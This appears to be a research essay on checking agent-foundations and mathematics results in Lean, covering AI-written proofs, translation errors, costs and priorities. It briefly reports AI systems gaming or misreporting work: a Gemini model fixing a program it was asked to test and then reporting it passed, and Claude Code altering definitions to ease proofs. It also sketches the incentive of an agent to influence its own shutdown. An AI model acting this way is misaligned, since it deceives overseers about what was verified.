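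One of those kernels, con-leche, can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and comes with a proof that it is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from sets. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, so the argument is partly circular, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if the proof depended on it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a runnable program might also have bugs, so another of the four kernels, con-ron, is a Rust version with a proof that it follows the same algorithm.

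For their verified HOL kernel, Kumar and colleagues proved that HOL's rules are sound. They could not also prove in HOL that HOL is consistent, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They did prove that HOL is consistent without its axiom of infinity, which guarantees an infinite collection of objects.

Their theorems rely on assumptions about sets, which they wrote as hypotheses instead of adding axioms to HOL4. To check that the assumptions other than infinity don't contradict one another, they built an example that satisfies them, using only finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on. The same test exposed the problem with the definition of a safe agent.

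Errors in the formal statement are a greater concern than bugs in the kernel. The Collatz proof needed unusual code and two separate bugs. By contrast, around one in eight of OpenAI's Lean developments did not state the main theorem of its paper.

### The proof in the paper and the proof in Lean

Lean may confirm a theorem whose written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, the model used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the new proof.

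OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations contains subtler differences between the paper and the Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker and does not confirm the lemma as printed. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the printed proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, but that mathematicians should still referee the paper.

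The uncounted symbols in the printed argument about DIMCID are a small example of the same problem.

Translating a whole book is harder than proving one fixed statement, because an AI system has to translate every definition too. In spring 2026 Meta announced Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, with 45,000 declarations. Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users whom Bastounis and colleagues quote, examined a book for which Meta had claimed success on 56% of the statements, and he could not find a statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

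Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text might define a number as the smallest n for which some equation has no solution. A faithful translator would have to determine whether such an n exists, which no program can do for every equation, even with an answer to the halting problem. For the equation x + y = n, no such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation that uses it compiles and treats the missing number as 0.

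Two searches on 6 December 2026 found no published reply to the paper. The impossibility result is less worrying than it sounds, though, because it concerns a translator that has to handle every possible text, and a reader has to judge only one. Authors can also choose definitions that make this mistake impossible. For example, Mathlib's `Nat.find` returns the smallest number with some property only if the author supplies a proof that such a number exists.

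Readers who only want to know whether two DupocBots cooperate can rely on the Lean theorem and ignore the printed argument. The mismatch between the printed and formal proofs matters more to readers who want to adapt the argument to a new kind of agent, because they need a correct explanation of why it works.

Some proof engineers argue that formal work can be as sloppy as any other code. They say that an early version of Google's Gemini, asked to test a faulty sorting program, fixed the program first and then reported that it had passed. One reply is that people should write the main statement themselves, with as little AI help as possible. The statement may still contain ordinary mistakes, but nobody will have chosen it because it was easy to prove.

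### How to judge a formalization without reading its proofs

Xena gives four questions for readers of AI-written Lean code. As paraphrased by Artificial Wasteland, they are whether the code matches the statement on the page, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. The procedure below starts with the automatic checks and adds tests for vacuous and conditional theorems.

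1. Compile the project in a sandbox, using the version of Lean that its authors used, and check it with several up-to-date kernels. If it fails, nothing else about it matters yet.
2. Find the Lean name of the main theorem and run `#print axioms` on it. Treat anything beyond the three standard axioms as an extra assumption, and reject the proof if the list includes `sorryAx`.
3. Put the Lean statement into ordinary words before looking again at the paper's version, then compare the two. Look up every definition that the statement uses, until only familiar library notions remain.
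4. Try the definitions on small cases with known answers. Include zero, the empty set, events with probability 0 and subtractions that should give a negative number.
5. Compare the hypotheses with the published theorem. If one of them is a step in the published proof instead of a condition of the theorem, the result is conditional, and that step needs its own proof.
6. Look for a checked example that satisfies all the hypotheses and resembles the agents in question, and for another that fails them. If the authors give neither, ask for them.
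7. If the printed argument matters, have someone referee it as though the Lean proof did not exist.

The first two steps take little time and no knowledge of decision theory. An AI system can help with the other steps by translating statements into words or searching for examples, but the Meta textbooks are a good reason not to let it make the final comparison.

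## What does a formalization cost, and what does it return?

Formal proofs have become much cheaper to write since 2024, because AI systems now do most of the writing. The table covers eight projects, from one finished in 2012 to two very large ones from 2026. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Project | Lines of code | Duration | People | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem in Rocq, finished in 2012 | – | 6 years | 15 | None |
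| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in Isabelle, 2018 | – | – | 2 | None reported |
| Incompleteness theorems and Solovay's theorem in Lean | – | 2023 to April 2025 | 2 | None |
| Classification of provability logics in Lean, with a reorganization of the code | – | About 3 weeks | 2 | Claude wrote many of the proofs |
| De Finetti's theorem in Lean | Over 42,000 | Just under 3 months | 1 | Extensive use of Claude and GPT models |
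| Programs with bounded proof search in Lean | 159,000 | About 2 months | 6 | Claude agents wrote most of the code |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 13 million | 11 days | 1 researcher giving instructions, in a small team | Dozens of Claude agents |
| Classification of finite simple groups in Lean | 43.1 million | 24 days | 31 named contributors | Dozens of agents |

Fifteen people took six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups with an odd number of elements, according to the China Science Daily report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). The AI workflow FormaTheoria formalized the same theorem and three others in about seven months of 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the earlier team also had to build much of the algebra library that the proof needed.

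The contrast is even sharper for Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard holds a five-year grant to formalize it. Claude agents did so in 11 days, but that figure excludes a lot of earlier work. The agents adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an older one, and they depended on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, credits to four people.

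Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me solved this by keeping a graph of which theorems depend on which, so any agent could see what to prove next.

The two rows on provability logic come from one project, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. Saitou and Noguchi proved the incompleteness theorems and Solovay's theorem without any AI-written code. They later used Claude for the classification theorem, which lists the logics that can describe provability in a theory, and by then they could use everything they had already built.

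### Why lines of code measure effort poorly

Duclaux and colleagues published a breakdown of their work on programs with bounded proof search. It lists the number of days on which someone saved changes to each part and its size in the released code.

| Step | Days with saved changes | Lines | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof system, programs and conditional theorems | 4 | 23,000 | 5,750 |
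| Proof that the system can verify its own proofs efficiently | 5 | 96,000 | 19,200 |
| Outcomes of the 78 pairings | 8 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| Programs that know only part of their opponent's code | 2 | 14,000 | 7,000 |
| Reorganization and audit | 5 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

Lines added per day vary by a factor of 16. The audit added the fewest, and part of that work was deleting unused code, but it makes the project easier to trust. A project can therefore improve while its line count falls. Days are also only a rough measure of effort, since someone may think about a definition for a week without saving anything.

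The length of a formalization also depends on the system and style. Nipkow and Wiedijk each formalized the same printed proof of Arrow's theorem, but Wiedijk's version is more than twice as long. Freer's line count covers three proofs of de Finetti's theorem, although the general version needs only one of them.

AI-written code makes the problem worse. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, about 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are program-generated boilerplate, and about 7% of the rest came from abandoned early attempts.

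Counting theorems instead of lines doesn't help much, because the count depends on whether supporting lemmas are included. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 theorems, an average of about 440 lines each, but its files also contain about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Including them lowers the average to 23 lines.

The agents doing the work found it hard to estimate the effort. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. One agent had labelled a lemma as a few days' work, but its proof needed a theorem that was expected to take months.

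### What the work costs in money

Few projects publish what they spent. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reports that its agents produced about six billion output tokens (words or parts of words), but it gives no price. That is about 460 tokens per line of the final code, far more than a line normally contains, so most of the output must have been reasoning and failed attempts.

The total rises by $60,000 for every $10 in the price of a million output tokens. The text that the agents read costs extra, and agents on a large project reread a lot of it.

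The closest published price is for ordinary software. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000 in usage charges, or 20 cents a line. At that rate, the 159,000 lines on bounded proof search would cost about $32,000, and the 42,000 lines on de Finetti's theorem about $8,400.

These figures are only a guide to the order of magnitude. A line of proof may take more attempts than a line of compiler code, because Lean rejects a proof with any gap, while a compiler can be useful even if it has bugs. The figures also leave out people's time.

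Smaller projects can cost much less. Anthropic's researchers used agents on three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes). The agents finished in three days.

### How much of the work is automatic?

The best test of automation in this field comes from *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*. The paper first proves the outcomes of all 45 pairings by hand, then presents a pipeline of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a checked theorem about how it plays. The pipeline proved 40 of the 45 outcomes (89%) again without human help.

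The abstract does not identify the five failures. They can't have been open problems, because people had already proved all 45.

The 89% probably overstates how well the pipeline would do on a new subject, because the definitions and supporting lemmas were already in place and every theorem had a known proof. The 45 theorems also resemble one another, so an argument that works for one pairing may need only small changes for the next.

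A failed proof attempt wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks the result. The kernel does not check the translation from ordinary language, however. "Cooperate if the other player will" could describe either DupocBot or CupodBot, which take opposite actions against their own copies when the budget is large. If an AI system chose the wrong program, it could still prove a valid theorem, but about a strategy the user didn't mean.

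Duclaux and colleagues also used AI agents to prove outcomes. The nine pairings they left undecided depend on the bounded consistency problem, so better automation of routine proofs would not settle them.

### What AI has not made cheap

Writing out proofs is the part of formalization where the work has fallen most. Saitou and Noguchi explain why AI is so well suited to it. Many proofs in logic go through every way of building a formula. A paper usually works out a few representative cases and omits the rest, but Lean requires all of them. Saitou and Noguchi saw little value in spending their own time on such code, so they wrote the main statements, chose the strategy and left the cases to Claude.

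Choosing definitions still takes expert judgement. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure themselves. For example, their definition of proof length had to give the names of the two actions the same length, because the argument about DupocBot and CupodBot swaps those names throughout a proof.

Projects also have to build any mathematics their proof library lacks. Freer (2026), in *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem*, reports significant gaps in Mathlib for each proof. Aldous's proof needed general results about reverse martingales, and the ergodic proof needed a way to apply the mean ergodic theorem to sequences of observations. AI can write much of this material, but someone must decide how general to make it, because a lemma that covers only one proof is quicker to write but less useful to anyone else.

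Somebody also has to check that the formal statements mean what they should. Saitou and Noguchi asked an AI system to formalize the famous result that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. These sequences of whole numbers can grow enormously, but they always reach 0 eventually. The AI's code has no `sorry` and no added axioms, but Saitou and Noguchi don't count the result among their achievements because they are still checking its definitions and statements by hand.

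This check was unusually easy for Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement takes one line and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Mathlib already contained it, so a program could confirm that the two statements matched. Agent foundations usually has no standard statement to compare with. For DupocBot, a reader has to understand ten definitions as well as the theorem.

Errors in intermediate statements matter less than errors in the statement of the final theorem. In the Fermat project, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Missing one would have wasted time, but it would not have changed the meaning of the final theorem.

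A formalization needs upkeep after the proof is finished. A project on bounded proof search that uses Foundation and Mathlib can stop compiling when either library changes. Pinning the library versions, as Saitou and Noguchi did for their paper, lets readers always check the same code, but other people then cannot easily combine that code with newer work.

Moving the code into Mathlib is a more lasting solution, because anyone who changes Mathlib must keep the rest of it working. But Mathlib has high standards for the code it accepts. Freer planned to move parts of the de Finetti project there and discussed improvements with the maintainers of its probability theory. Anthropic says its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

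### What formalization gives back

Formalization can catch errors that readers have missed, such as the one that Férée and colleagues corrected in a published proof about provability logic. It may also settle whether a proof is correct when referees find that hard to judge. For example, a 2022 preprint announced an exact list of the laws of provability for Heyting arithmetic, a version of Peano arithmetic without the rule that every statement is either true or false. Logicians had long wanted such a list. The preprint was still under review when Saitou and Noguchi wrote in 2026, and they plan to formalize its argument.

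Formalization also exposes hidden or doubtful hypotheses. For example, Duclaux and colleagues first stated as an explicit hypothesis that a proof system can verify its own proofs efficiently, and they had theorems conditional on it after four days of commits. Proving the hypothesis took five more days, and the proof makes up 60% of their code.

Other projects can reuse a formalization's definitions. Duclaux and colleagues built their proof system on Foundation, so they didn't have to define Peano arithmetic or encode its proofs as numbers from scratch. They then reused their own work to study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a probability for each program its opponent might be. The saved changes for this extension span two days.

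One program in the extension is a cautious version of DupocBot. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the program assigns a 60% probability to facing DupocBot and 40% to facing DefectBot. If it can prove that DupocBot would cooperate, it cooperates. DefectBot can then exploit it, which could never happen to the original DupocBot.

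Formalization can also lead to new results. Anyone formalizing an argument in Lean has to settle on one proof system. Duclaux and colleagues chose one that treats the two actions alike, which let them prove the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot. They might have found the same argument on paper, but only after making the same choice.

They also used the checked outcomes as data. They calculated every Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one of eight of their programs. In every equilibrium that guarantees cooperation, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. They then simulated 1,000 populations in which successful programs spread, and all ended in full cooperation.

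Two of the pairings depend on the open question about proof length, so Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulation with the other possible answer. This time 959 of the 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. The calculations ran outside Lean, so only the table of outcomes has a machine-checked proof.

Much of the benefit of formalizing came from having to choose exact definitions, which takes little code. For example, the match between DupocBot and CupodBot depends on a careful definition of the proof system, but not on the 96,000 lines about verifying proofs efficiently. Those lines matter for DupocBot's cooperation with its own copy and for the correction about DIMCID.

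### Do the definitions change too fast?

One objection is that agent foundations is too young to formalize. Garrabrant moved from Cartesian frames to finite factored sets within about a year, and functional decision theory still has no agreed definition of its central idea. A team could spend months formalizing a theory and then find that its author had replaced it. When a large formalization took fifteen people six years, this risk was a strong reason to wait.

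The objection is weaker when proofs take little effort to produce. If an author changes a definition, AI agents can try to prove all the old theorems again, and Lean will identify the proofs that no longer work. Some will need small repairs, and others will fail because the theorem has become false. An author who revises a forum post has no comparable way to check which later results still hold.

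There is still little evidence for this reply. The pipeline re-proved 40 of 45 outcomes, but it used the original definitions. A better test would change a definition, such as how programs simulate each other, and then run the pipeline on all 45 pairings. The extension to partial transparency comes closer, because Duclaux and colleagues had to change both the language of programs and the evaluator, but they added to their definitions rather than replacing them.

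After each change, a person would also have to read the new definitions and decide whether the theorems still answer the original question. AI has not made this work much easier. It is manageable with ten definitions, and it is a good reason to keep the number small.

The objection is strongest when a large body of code depends on one debatable choice. A new way of measuring proof length could force Duclaux and colleagues to redo much of their 96,000-line proof. It therefore makes sense to formalize a new theory's definitions and a few simple theorems first, and to leave the laborious supporting results as explicit hypotheses until the definitions settle. The objection hardly applies to de Finetti's theorem, Nash equilibrium or Peano arithmetic, whose definitions have been stable for decades.

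## Which results most need checking?

Cheap proofs don't make it possible to formalize everything, because people still have to write and read the definitions. Six questions help to decide where to start:

- How much later work depends on the result?
- How closely have people other than its author read the proof?
- How long and intricate is the proof?
- How settled are the definitions?
- What would follow if the result were false?
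- How much would checking cost?

A long proof with few readers and shifting definitions is more likely to contain a material error, meaning one that changes what the theorem implies about agents. The harm from such an error depends on how much other work relies on the theorem and what people do with it. A simple rule combines these considerations:

value of checking = (chance of a material error × harm if nobody notices it) − cost.

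The table below applies the rule to logical induction and to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Kosoy and Alex Appel. The numbers are illustrative, but one has a real counterpart. Kosoy reports in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that her research group spent about $400,000 in a year, so an error that spoiled a year of the group's work would waste roughly that much.

| | Logical induction | Infra-Bayesianism |
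|---|---|---|
| Chance of a material error | 2% | 10% |
| Harm if nobody notices | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected harm | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of checking | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Value of checking | $10,000 | −$20,000 |
| Value if the whole cost falls tenfold | $19,000 | $34,000 |
| Value if only the cost of proofs falls tenfold | $17,200 | $7,000 |

At the original costs, logical induction comes first and infra-Bayesianism isn't worth checking. The order changes once costs fall by more than a factor of 2.5. If the whole cost falls tenfold, infra-Bayesianism comes first, because expected harm then makes up most of the difference.

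In the last row, people's work on definitions makes up $2,000 of the cost for logical induction and $30,000 for infra-Bayesianism, and this part doesn't get cheaper. Logical induction stays first under these assumptions, which are closer to how costs have moved so far. The larger budget in Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* is $5,000 a month, of which $4,000 is salary and $500 pays for AI and servers. The mathematician who wrote the proposal plans to write all the definitions and statements without AI, after seeing Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

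The rule assumes that checking would find any material error, and it gives no credit for definitions that later projects can reuse.

### Nine candidates

The table gives one central result for each candidate. "None found" refers to web searches on 6 December 2026.

| Candidate | Central result | Machine checking so far |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | For every deductive process, there is a computable market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. | None found |
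| Infra-Bayesianism | After an observation, the agent ranks its remaining plans exactly as it would have ranked them beforehand. | None found |
| Bounded Löb | If a proof system that can verify its own proofs efficiently proves □ₖA(k) → A(k) for all k at once, it proves A(k) for every large enough k. | Done for one system |
| Self-trust and tiling | With a large-cardinal assumption, HOL can prove, for any given φ, that φ holds if plain HOL proves it. | Implemented in HOL4 |
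| Finite factored sets | Two properties are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given it in every distribution that makes the factors independent. | Begun in HOL, extent unclear |
| Natural latents | If Λ makes two observations independent, and either observation alone determines Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. | Not searched |
| Power-seeking | If the futures that action a leaves open include a relabelled copy of those that action b leaves open, at least as many reassignments of rewards favour a as favour b. | Not searched |
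| Corrigibility | An expected-utility maximiser that can freely change its chance of being shut down has no reason to do so only if it expects equal utility either way. | Not searched |
| Coherence | An agent that prefers in a circle, and pays a little for each swap it prefers, can end up with what it started with and less money. | Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem done |

Some of these results have very short proofs. In their work on natural latents, John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two models must have matching latents, the hidden variables a model uses to explain its observations. In the table's version, the latent Λ′ can be read off either of two observations, and the two readings always agree. Given the other latent, Λ, the observations are independent, so the readings are too. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so each value of Λ leaves only one possible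 value for Λ′.

Real observations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly. Levine describes natural latents as conditions that are robust to approximation, and a standard inequality about entropy shows why. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the sum of three errors: the information the observations still share given Λ, the uncertainty about Λ′ given the first observation, and the uncertainty about Λ′ given the second. If each error is 0.01 bits, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most 0.03 bits. Checking would be more useful for versions with weaker conditions, which need longer arguments.

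The power-seeking result, from work led by Alex Turner, is a counting argument. Suppose action a leads to a choice of three outcomes, action b leads to a fourth, and all four have different rewards. The rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best outcome is one of the three available after a. The published theorems extend this reasoning to decisions over time.

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. If such an agent expects utility U₁ when shut down and U₀ when left running, and shutdown has probability q, its expected utility is q·U₁ + (1 − q)·U₀. Raising q by 0.01 changes this by 0.01·(U₁ − U₀), so the agent has an incentive to change q unless U₁ and U₀ are equal. Published impossibility results allow for more general preferences and for agents that give up utility to influence the shutdown button, but this incentive is the basic difficulty.

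The theorem on finite factored sets has a harder proof. The proof of one direction turns probabilities into polynomials and uses unique factorization of polynomials, which is already in Mathlib.

Outside reviewers have assessed the self-trust result. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews* knew of no earlier system in which a general-purpose proof assistant could reason about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs, and so on to any depth. The depth depends on the size of the large cardinal one assumes.

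The main remaining question about bounded Löb is an unsolved mathematical problem. Levine asks how long the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion can be when its hypothesis has a proof of k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a usable proof-search budget for programs like DupocBot.

### What infra-Bayesianism generalizes

A Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each assigning probabilities to everything the agent might observe. Most guarantees about its learning assume that the true environment is on the list. This assumption is unrealistic when the environment contains the agent itself and other systems just as complex.

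*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose action B always loses a point and action A loses nothing, whatever the agent observes. The agent has a list of possible environments, and in each of them every observation depends only on the agent's latest action and on chance. The agent takes B while its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, then switches permanently to A once the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin tosses, it takes B twice on average, and in every other environment on the list the average is below three. By the usual definition, the agent has learned to act well in every environment on its list. But in a world where the observations alternate forever, it never stops taking B.

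Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's online name) and Vanessa Kosoy, gives the example of knowing only that every other bit is 0. The hypothesis is then the set of all distributions with that property. A closed convex set of distributions is called a credal set. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected payoff across the set, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this rule follows from natural axioms about preference.

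Credal sets alone don't give a good way to learn from an observation. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two games it is playing. COPY gives a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

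Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly a good idea. The table shows the expected payoffs of the two ways to complete the plan. The first number in each sum comes from the coin landing tails.

| If the coin lands heads, say | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

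Before the toss, the agent prefers the plan of saying "tails" however the coin lands. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent discards the tails branch. Each answer then yields 1 in one game and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The solution is to remember what the other branch was worth. Each member of the set becomes a scaled distribution with an offset b added to its expected payoff. After the coin lands heads, b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, which gives the same totals as the table. For finitely many histories, the general proof is a few lines of Lean:

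```lean
theorem update_consistent {H : Type} [Fintype H]
    (m L f g : H → ℝ) (b : ℝ) :
    (∑ h, m h * L h * f h) + (b + ∑ h, m h * (1 - L h) * g h) =
    (∑ h, m h * (L h * f h + (1 - L h) * g h)) + b := by
  have e : ∀ h, m h * (L h * f h + (1 - L h) * g h) =
      m h * L h * f h + m h * (1 - L h) * g h := fun h => by ring
  simp only [e, Finset.sum_add_distrib]
  ring
```

Here `m` is the scaled distribution, and `L` is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest. The left side is the value of plan `f` after the update. The right side is the value, before the update, of following `f` in histories that fit and `g` in the others. The two sides are equal for every member of the set, so the worst cases are equal too. The theory then rescales the values, which doesn't change their order.

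Infra-Bayesianism also covers Newcomb's problem, using a device called Nirvana. In one environment the predictor expects the player to take one box, and in another it expects the player to take two. A player who contradicts the prediction receives an infinite reward. The worst case is therefore a correct prediction, which gives $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two, so the agent takes one box. This version fails for agents that choose at random, and another version, with a finite reward, covers fewer problems.

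### Where the proofs are and how to check them

Kosoy and Appel published the theory in August 2020 as a series of forum posts, with long proofs in separate posts. A later proof post, *LBIT Proofs 1*, opens with advice to contact the author because "the proofs aren't very edited". Newer results have appeared as preprints, including *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). That paper includes a family of hypotheses that each specify a recommended action for each situation and a lower bound on a certain average, with no predictions about the other actions.

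Later work still relies on the original posts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. To save memory, the program stores only certain extreme members of each set, and the paper cites a 2020 post by Appel for the result that the other members never affect the worst case.

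Diffractor and Vanessa no longer recommend their introduction, because its notation is obsolete, though it contains some results that appear nowhere else. They direct readers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which proves the basic learning results for credal sets. Gelb broke one of the original proofs into smaller lemmas and replaced part of another. A second person has therefore worked through the original results, which is some evidence that they are sound. The rewritten proofs are also easier to formalize. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* covers the background theory and relies on textbook topology and measure theory, much of which is in Mathlib.

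A formalizer might also find that some of the older proofs are harder than they need to be. The first lemma in *LBIT Proofs 1* concerns two bounded continuous functions, f and f′, that differ by at most ε on a compact set C. It provides a third such function that equals f′ on C, stays within ε of f everywhere, and is no further from f′ than f is. The proof uses Michael's selection theorem, a fairly advanced result about choosing points continuously from sets. But a simple formula also works:

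max(f(x) − ε, min(f(x) + ε, f′(x))).

This moves f′(x) just far enough to be within ε of f(x), and leaves it unchanged where it is already that close. The formula works even if C isn't compact, and on more general spaces than the lemma covers. The lemma is still true, and one lemma is little evidence about the rest. But these posts may take less work to check than you would expect from their length.

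The higher-order logic based on infra-Bayesianism isn't ready to formalize. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* describes attempts to interpret its sentences as sets of beliefs, with "and" as the intersection of two sets, but none of them worked for the full logic. One problem is that a small change in the sets can abruptly change their intersection. For example, the belief that a quantity is exactly 0 contradicts the belief that it is exactly 1/n, however large n is. But as n grows, the second belief approaches the first, and a belief doesn't contradict itself. A more limited, first-order logic on finite sets avoids these problems. It therefore makes sense to formalize the finite theory first, then credal sets on infinite histories, and to leave the higher-order logic until somebody finds an interpretation that works.

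### Are the proofs the weak point?

The best argument against this programme is that bad definitions are a greater risk to agent foundations than bad proofs. A kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of an agent, but not that any real system fits the definition. The Manifund proposal accepts much of this. It describes the field as being at a "pre-formalization stage", where people lack good definitions and conjectures more than they lack proofs, and adds that nobody really has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system.

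The power-seeking theorems are about agents that choose the best policy for a given reward. Levine, citing a 2022 essay by Turner, says that AI systems trained on a reward often don't adopt that reward as their goal. If so, we may learn little about trained systems from even a flawless proof about optimal policies. An error in the proof would then do little harm, so checking it would be less valuable.

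The usual reply is that exact definitions make it easier to argue about whether they fit. Levine takes this view of goals and beliefs, and wants definitions precise enough to measure whether an AI system has them. Kosoy hopes eventually to prove that methods for aligning AI work "under clear, well-defined assumptions", which critics could then examine one at a time. The agent that takes B forever supports the reply, because an exact definition of learning made it possible to construct that counterexample. The same review concludes that the general guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", but that the theory may still help researchers make progress toward better ones.

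Coherence theorems are another good example. People often take them to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or others can exploit it. The dispute over this claim is largely about whether the agent can remember past offers, which a formal statement would have to specify. Suppose an agent prefers a trip to Paris with breakfast to the same trip without it, but has no preference between a trip to Rome and either of these. It might swap Paris with breakfast for Rome, then Rome for Paris without breakfast, and end up worse off. If it remembers past offers, it can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has used this kind of reply to argue that incomplete preferences need not be exploitable.

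The reply is persuasive, but it mainly supports formalizing definitions and statements. The example about trips to Paris and Rome, for instance, needs no long proof. The Manifund proposal would provide most of this benefit with files containing the definitions, theorem statements and a few simple tests, with the difficult proofs left as `sorry`. That would be worth doing for all nine candidates, while complete proofs can wait until the definitions are stable.

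### The order of priority

This ranking is a judgement based on the six questions, since nobody has measured the chance of an error in any of these results.

1. Logical induction. Many later results depend on it, its proofs are long, and its definitions have been stable since 2016. The existence theorem without computability is a fairly cheap first step.
2. The core of infra-Bayesianism, starting with finite histories and credal sets. Its proofs have probably had fewer careful readers than any others near the top of this list, and new work relies on them. It comes second because its general definitions are still changing.
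3. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. Everything in it is finite and the definitions are clear. Readers found several faulty edge cases in Garrabrant's earlier theory of Cartesian frames, so similar slips are possible here.
4. Natural latents. The exact version would take little work, and the approximate versions matter more because real data never fit the conditions perfectly. Some of the definitions may still change.
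5. Coherence theorems. A great deal of argument about AI rests on them, but the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem already has machine-checked proofs, and the doubts about exploitation are public. The most useful step would be an exact statement of which agents others can exploit.
6. Self-trust and tiling. An error could be serious for an agent that builds its own successor, but HOL4 already covers an important case, and there are several competing definitions of trust.
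7. Corrigibility impossibility results. Their basic arguments are short enough to check by hand, and researchers still disagree about what corrigibility requires.
8. Power-seeking theorems. They have been through peer review, and the main doubt is whether they apply to trained systems.
9. Bounded Löb. It already has a machine-checked proof for a suitable system, so new work should go into finding an explicit threshold for k.
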